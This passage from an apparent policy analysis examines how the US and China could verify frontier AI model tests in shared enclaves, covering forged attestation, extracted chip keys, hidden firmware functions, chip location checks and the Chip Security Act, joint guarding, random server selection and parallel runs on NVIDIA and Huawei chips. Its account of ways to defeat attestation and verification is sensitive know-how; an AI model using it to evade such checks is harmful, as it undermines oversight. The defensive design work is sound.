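An extracted key also works away from the server it came from. A Verifier should accept reports only from a short list of CPUs and accelerators whose identities both sides recorded at installation, so that a key extracted from any other machine is useless.

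### False results and stolen secrets

Suppose an enclave in China tests a Chinese model on secret American questions. If China forges the attestation, it can report that a dangerous model is harmless. If China reads the server's memory instead, the score may be correct, but China learns the questions and can train its next model to fail them.

A hidden function in an NVIDIA chip could leak the weights of China's own model, or raise the model's score so that China appears to have broken the agreement.

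| Failure | Who could cause it | Who is harmed | Can the victim recover? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A forbidden model passes | The Prover, or a manufacturer under its control | The Verifier | Yes, with a new test, if anyone notices |
| A permitted model fails | The Verifier, or a manufacturer under its control | The Prover | Yes, with a new test, but after a public dispute |
| Test questions leak | The Prover, its manufacturer or the host | The Verifier | Mostly, by writing new questions |
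| Weights or training records leak | The Verifier, its manufacturer or the host | The Prover | No |

A forged report can also cause a leak. If the United States trusts the report and encrypts its questions for an unprotected machine, whoever runs the machine can read them.

The Verifier has no secrets to lose in the Prover's own data center, so the main danger there is false attestation. However, the Prover can also be alone with the chips there for months. The attacks of 2025 therefore count most heavily against having China make its commitments through confidential computing, and much less against a small enclave guarded by both sides.

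Nuclear inspectors have faced the same two problems. From 1996 to 2002, the United States, Russia and the IAEA worked on equipment that would measure secret warhead material and show only whether it met agreed criteria. "Authentication" meant assuring the inspectors that the equipment measured correctly, and "certification" meant assuring the owner that it leaked no secrets. Whichever side last had private access to the equipment could have altered it. The project produced technical work on such devices, but the parties never put the system into service.

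### Beijing's objections to the H20

In July 2025, soon after Washington agreed to let NVIDIA resume sales of the H20, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned the company to explain whether the chip had security vulnerabilities. Shilov's *China raises security concerns over Nvidia's H20 Chips* relays a Reuters report that Chinese officials feared the chip might expose user data or contain hidden tracking functions. The regulator also cited American experts as saying that NVIDIA's technology for tracking chips and shutting them down remotely was mature. It did not publish technical evidence that the H20 had either function.

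Both fears stemmed partly from a plan in Congress. Earlier in 2025, Representative Bill Foster, a former physicist who has designed chips, told Reuters that he would propose rules for tracking exported chips and preventing unlicensed ones from starting up. He said much of the tracking technology was already built into NVIDIA's chips, and independent experts interviewed by Reuters agreed.

NVIDIA answered that its chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors", as Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia opposes potential kill switch feature in exported chips* (2025) reports. The company argued that such features would give hackers a way in.

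NVIDIA's denial that its chips contain a backdoor is plausible, since the discovery of one would ruin its business abroad. But the denial would not satisfy a suspicious government, because Chinese examiners would have as much trouble finding a hidden function in an H20 as American examiners would in a Huawei Ascend. Beijing also has a commercial motive to object, because it prefers domestic chips. Alibaba and Baidu have continued to rent out NVIDIA servers with confidential computing, which suggests that the authorities tolerate them for business use. Getting the authorities to accept them for foreign inspection of an unreleased frontier model would be harder.

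China's official statements in November 2026 concerned access to chips. After BIS released the Remote Access Rule, the Ministry of Commerce threatened countermeasures, according to The Straits Times' *China warns US of retaliation over new AI chip restrictions*. Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun called the US measures "economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction" (Global Times, *China reiterates stance on US export controls after Trump’s chip remarks*). China did not withdraw its complaint about hidden functions in these statements.

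### Location checks on exported chips

The Chip Security Act, introduced in Congress in May 2025, would require some form of chip tracking under US law. A text published by the House Rules Committee (2026) in June 2026 would give the Commerce Department one year to require a "chip security mechanism" for covered chips that companies export, or transfer within a foreign country. The mechanism would have to allow "reliable verification" of whether a chip had been illegally diverted. Chipmakers would also have to tell the government if they suspected chips had reached prohibited users, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*.

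The bill was close to passage in early December 2026. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reported on December 4, citing unnamed sources, that congressional leaders and the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee had approved attaching it to the annual defense bill. Both houses still had to pass that package, as they have every year for half a century. The package also includes the AI Overwatch Act, which is meant to block sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. As of November, the Trump administration had not endorsed either measure, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026).

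The mechanism can be outside the chip. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO 2026) lists on-site audits and legal attestations alongside location trackers.

A tracker can estimate a chip's location by timing its replies. A server at a known location sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it and sends it back. A signal travels at most 300 kilometers per millisecond, so if the reply arrives after 4 milliseconds, the chip is no more than 600 kilometers away. Answering late can only make the chip seem farther away. Like attestation, the method depends on keeping the chip's private key secret. Scher and Thiergart warn that anyone who extracts the key can put another device near the server to answer in the chip's place.

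Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* points out that a location check does not require a backdoor. Foundation for American Innovation's *The Chip Security Act*, which supports the bill, says a small team has demonstrated such a check on an H100 with publicly available software. In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which NVIDIA belongs, called the bill's requirements "potentially infeasible". But Foster says NVIDIA's representatives privately told him "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). NVIDIA did not respond to requests to confirm this.

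The bill would not let anyone switch off a diverted chip. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* reports that an earlier draft prohibited features that could disable a chip without due process. But Foster plans a stricter bill for 2027 that would require each advanced processor to check its operating license before connecting, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026). That would come close to the remote shutdown that Beijing raised in 2025.

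On November 30, 2026, NVIDIA announced that cloud companies outside the United States that specialize in renting out accelerators will have to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which lets them prove the identity and location of their chips in BIS audits. The software already covers more than 100,000 accelerators. NVIDIA also said that a new team would work with the US "Intelligence and National Security community". The company presents the team as part of its compliance program, but Chinese officials will probably view this cooperation with suspicion.

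Fleet Intelligence is at least visible. An open-source program on the server collects data and sends it to NVIDIA's cloud, according to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026). Fleet Intelligence supports Hopper, but adds cryptographic attestation only for Blackwell and Rubin. China and the United States could leave the program out of the software they approve for an enclave.

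Everyone would know where a verification enclave was, so a location check would reveal nothing new. But the check would need a data connection out of a building that should have as few as possible, and China would have to trust that the connection carried only location data. The bill might allow audits instead, in which case BIS could accept a daily chip count by the resident inspectors. The agreement should secure this exemption from the location check before any chips arrive.

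### Who controls the keys?

NVIDIA controls almost everything that makes a Hopper attestation report believable, and Intel or AMD has similar power over the host CPU. No Chinese organization has a comparable role.

| What the manufacturer controls | What it could do if it cheated or obeyed a secret order | Partial defense |
|---|---|---|
| The root certificate | Certify a fake chip | Accept only chips listed at installation |
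| The chip's private key at the factory | Keep a copy and imitate a real chip | Watch the machines and their cables |
| The key that signs firmware | Approve firmware with a hidden function | Freeze the firmware and check its fingerprint |
| The revocation list | Declare genuine chips invalid | Agree in advance on how to handle revocations |

The firmware defense works only against later changes. If the hidden function was in the original firmware, or in the circuits that take the fingerprint, the report would look normal.

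The US government can clearly interrupt supply. Export law covers software as well as chips, so BIS could restrict firmware updates too.

It is less certain that the government could force NVIDIA to sign something false. The best-known test came in 2016, when a court ordered Apple to write and sign software that would help the FBI unlock an iPhone. Apple refused, and the government dropped the case after it got into the phone by other means, so no appeals court decided the question. Surveillance law also allows secret orders for technical assistance, but no public ruling establishes that such an order could make a chipmaker falsify attestation. China would also have to plan for the possibility that NVIDIA would help voluntarily or that an intelligence agency would steal the keys.

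China's problem is greatest when it is the Verifier. If American data centers used NVIDIA attestations to prove their compliance, China would have to rely on an American company to certify that the United States was telling the truth. The United States has similar doubts about Huawei, and neither government is likely to accept attestations from the other country's company without other evidence.

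### Guarding the machines together

Scher and Thiergart argue that physical access can often substitute for technical mechanisms that are not ready. Joint guards, cameras and seals would make it much harder for either country to attack the hardware or swap a listed chip for another. These measures address the weakness that TEE.fail exposed, since an attacker needs time alone with the server to exploit it.

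Guards cannot detect a hidden function already in a chip when it arrives. They are also practical only for a modest number of machines. Watching eight accelerators around the clock is easy, but the training run in the earlier example would use about 146,000 chips, and the owner's technicians would have to make repairs and replacements every day.

A protective enclosure could reduce the need for guards. Scher and Thiergart describe a secure processor that sits next to the AI chip and controls what the chip may do, inside a casing that destroys the chip if someone tampers with it. In 2024 they estimated that engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and fit it to existing chips. Both countries would then have to trust whoever made the enclosure.

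### Choosing chips at random

Random selection protects against a manufacturer or government that alters particular machines on their way to the enclave. For example, suppose the two sides buy 100 identical servers from ordinary commercial stock, then randomly pick 20 to take apart and one to use.

An attacker who alters a single server has a 1 percent chance that the enclave will use it. Altering more raises that chance, but also makes it likelier that examiners will find one. If *m* servers are altered, the chance that the enclave uses an altered server while all 20 examined ones are clean is

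(*m* ÷ 100) × C(100 − *m*, 20) ÷ C(99, 20)

where C(*n*, 20) is the number of ways to pick 20 servers from *n*. The attacker does best with *m* = 4, and even then the chance is only about 2 percent. With *m* = 10 it falls to 1.2 percent. As with the Ascends, this assumes that examiners recognize an alteration when they see one.

Where the servers come from would affect whether each side trusts them. H20s already in Chinese data centers would reassure Beijing, because NVIDIA could not have known years ago which ones an enclave would use. But Chinese engineers have had unsupervised access to those chips, so Washington would prefer new ones. Both sides would find it easier to accept chips that they chose together from stock in a third country and kept under constant observation afterwards.

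Random selection does nothing about a function built into every chip, or about a manufacturer that kept copies of the keys.

### Running the test on both countries' chips

Those remaining threats come from the manufacturer. The two sides could reduce them by running every test on both an NVIDIA server and a Huawei Ascend server, and accepting the score only if the results agree. BIS would have to permit the use of the Ascends.

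Parallel runs protect strongly against a false result from a rigged chip. A Chinese backdoor in the Ascend would presumably make a Chinese model look safe, while an American backdoor in the NVIDIA chip would make the same model look dangerous. Even if both chips were rigged, their scores would be unlikely to match. Because the comparison covers the real test, it could also expose a backdoor that stayed inactive during a trial run. The guards are still necessary because the comparison would not stop an operator who had physical control of both servers and forged both reports.

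Using both types of chip makes a false score less likely but a leak more likely, because a false score gets through only if both machines fail, while a leak requires only one to fail. If each type had an independent 10 percent chance of being compromised, both would be compromised 1 percent of the time and at least one 19 percent of the time. The United States could limit its exposure by sending only a random sample of its questions to the Ascend, but China could not do the same with its model, because both machines need all of it. A sealed, shielded room without a network connection would therefore matter even more than with one type of chip.

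If the NVIDIA server reports 163 correct answers out of 200 and the Ascend reports 161, rounding may explain the difference. If the Ascend reports 120, something is wrong, but neither side can tell from the scores alone which machine is at fault.

They could settle the dispute by recomputing a few of the contested answers on ordinary CPUs. Each side could choose its own CPUs and run them in the same guarded room. A dense trillion-parameter model needs about two trillion operations per token, so a question of 500 tokens with a one-letter answer takes about 10¹⁵ operations. A CPU doing a trillion operations per second would finish in about 17 minutes. That is far too slow for a full inspection, but fast enough to check the few dozen answers on which the two accelerators disagreed.
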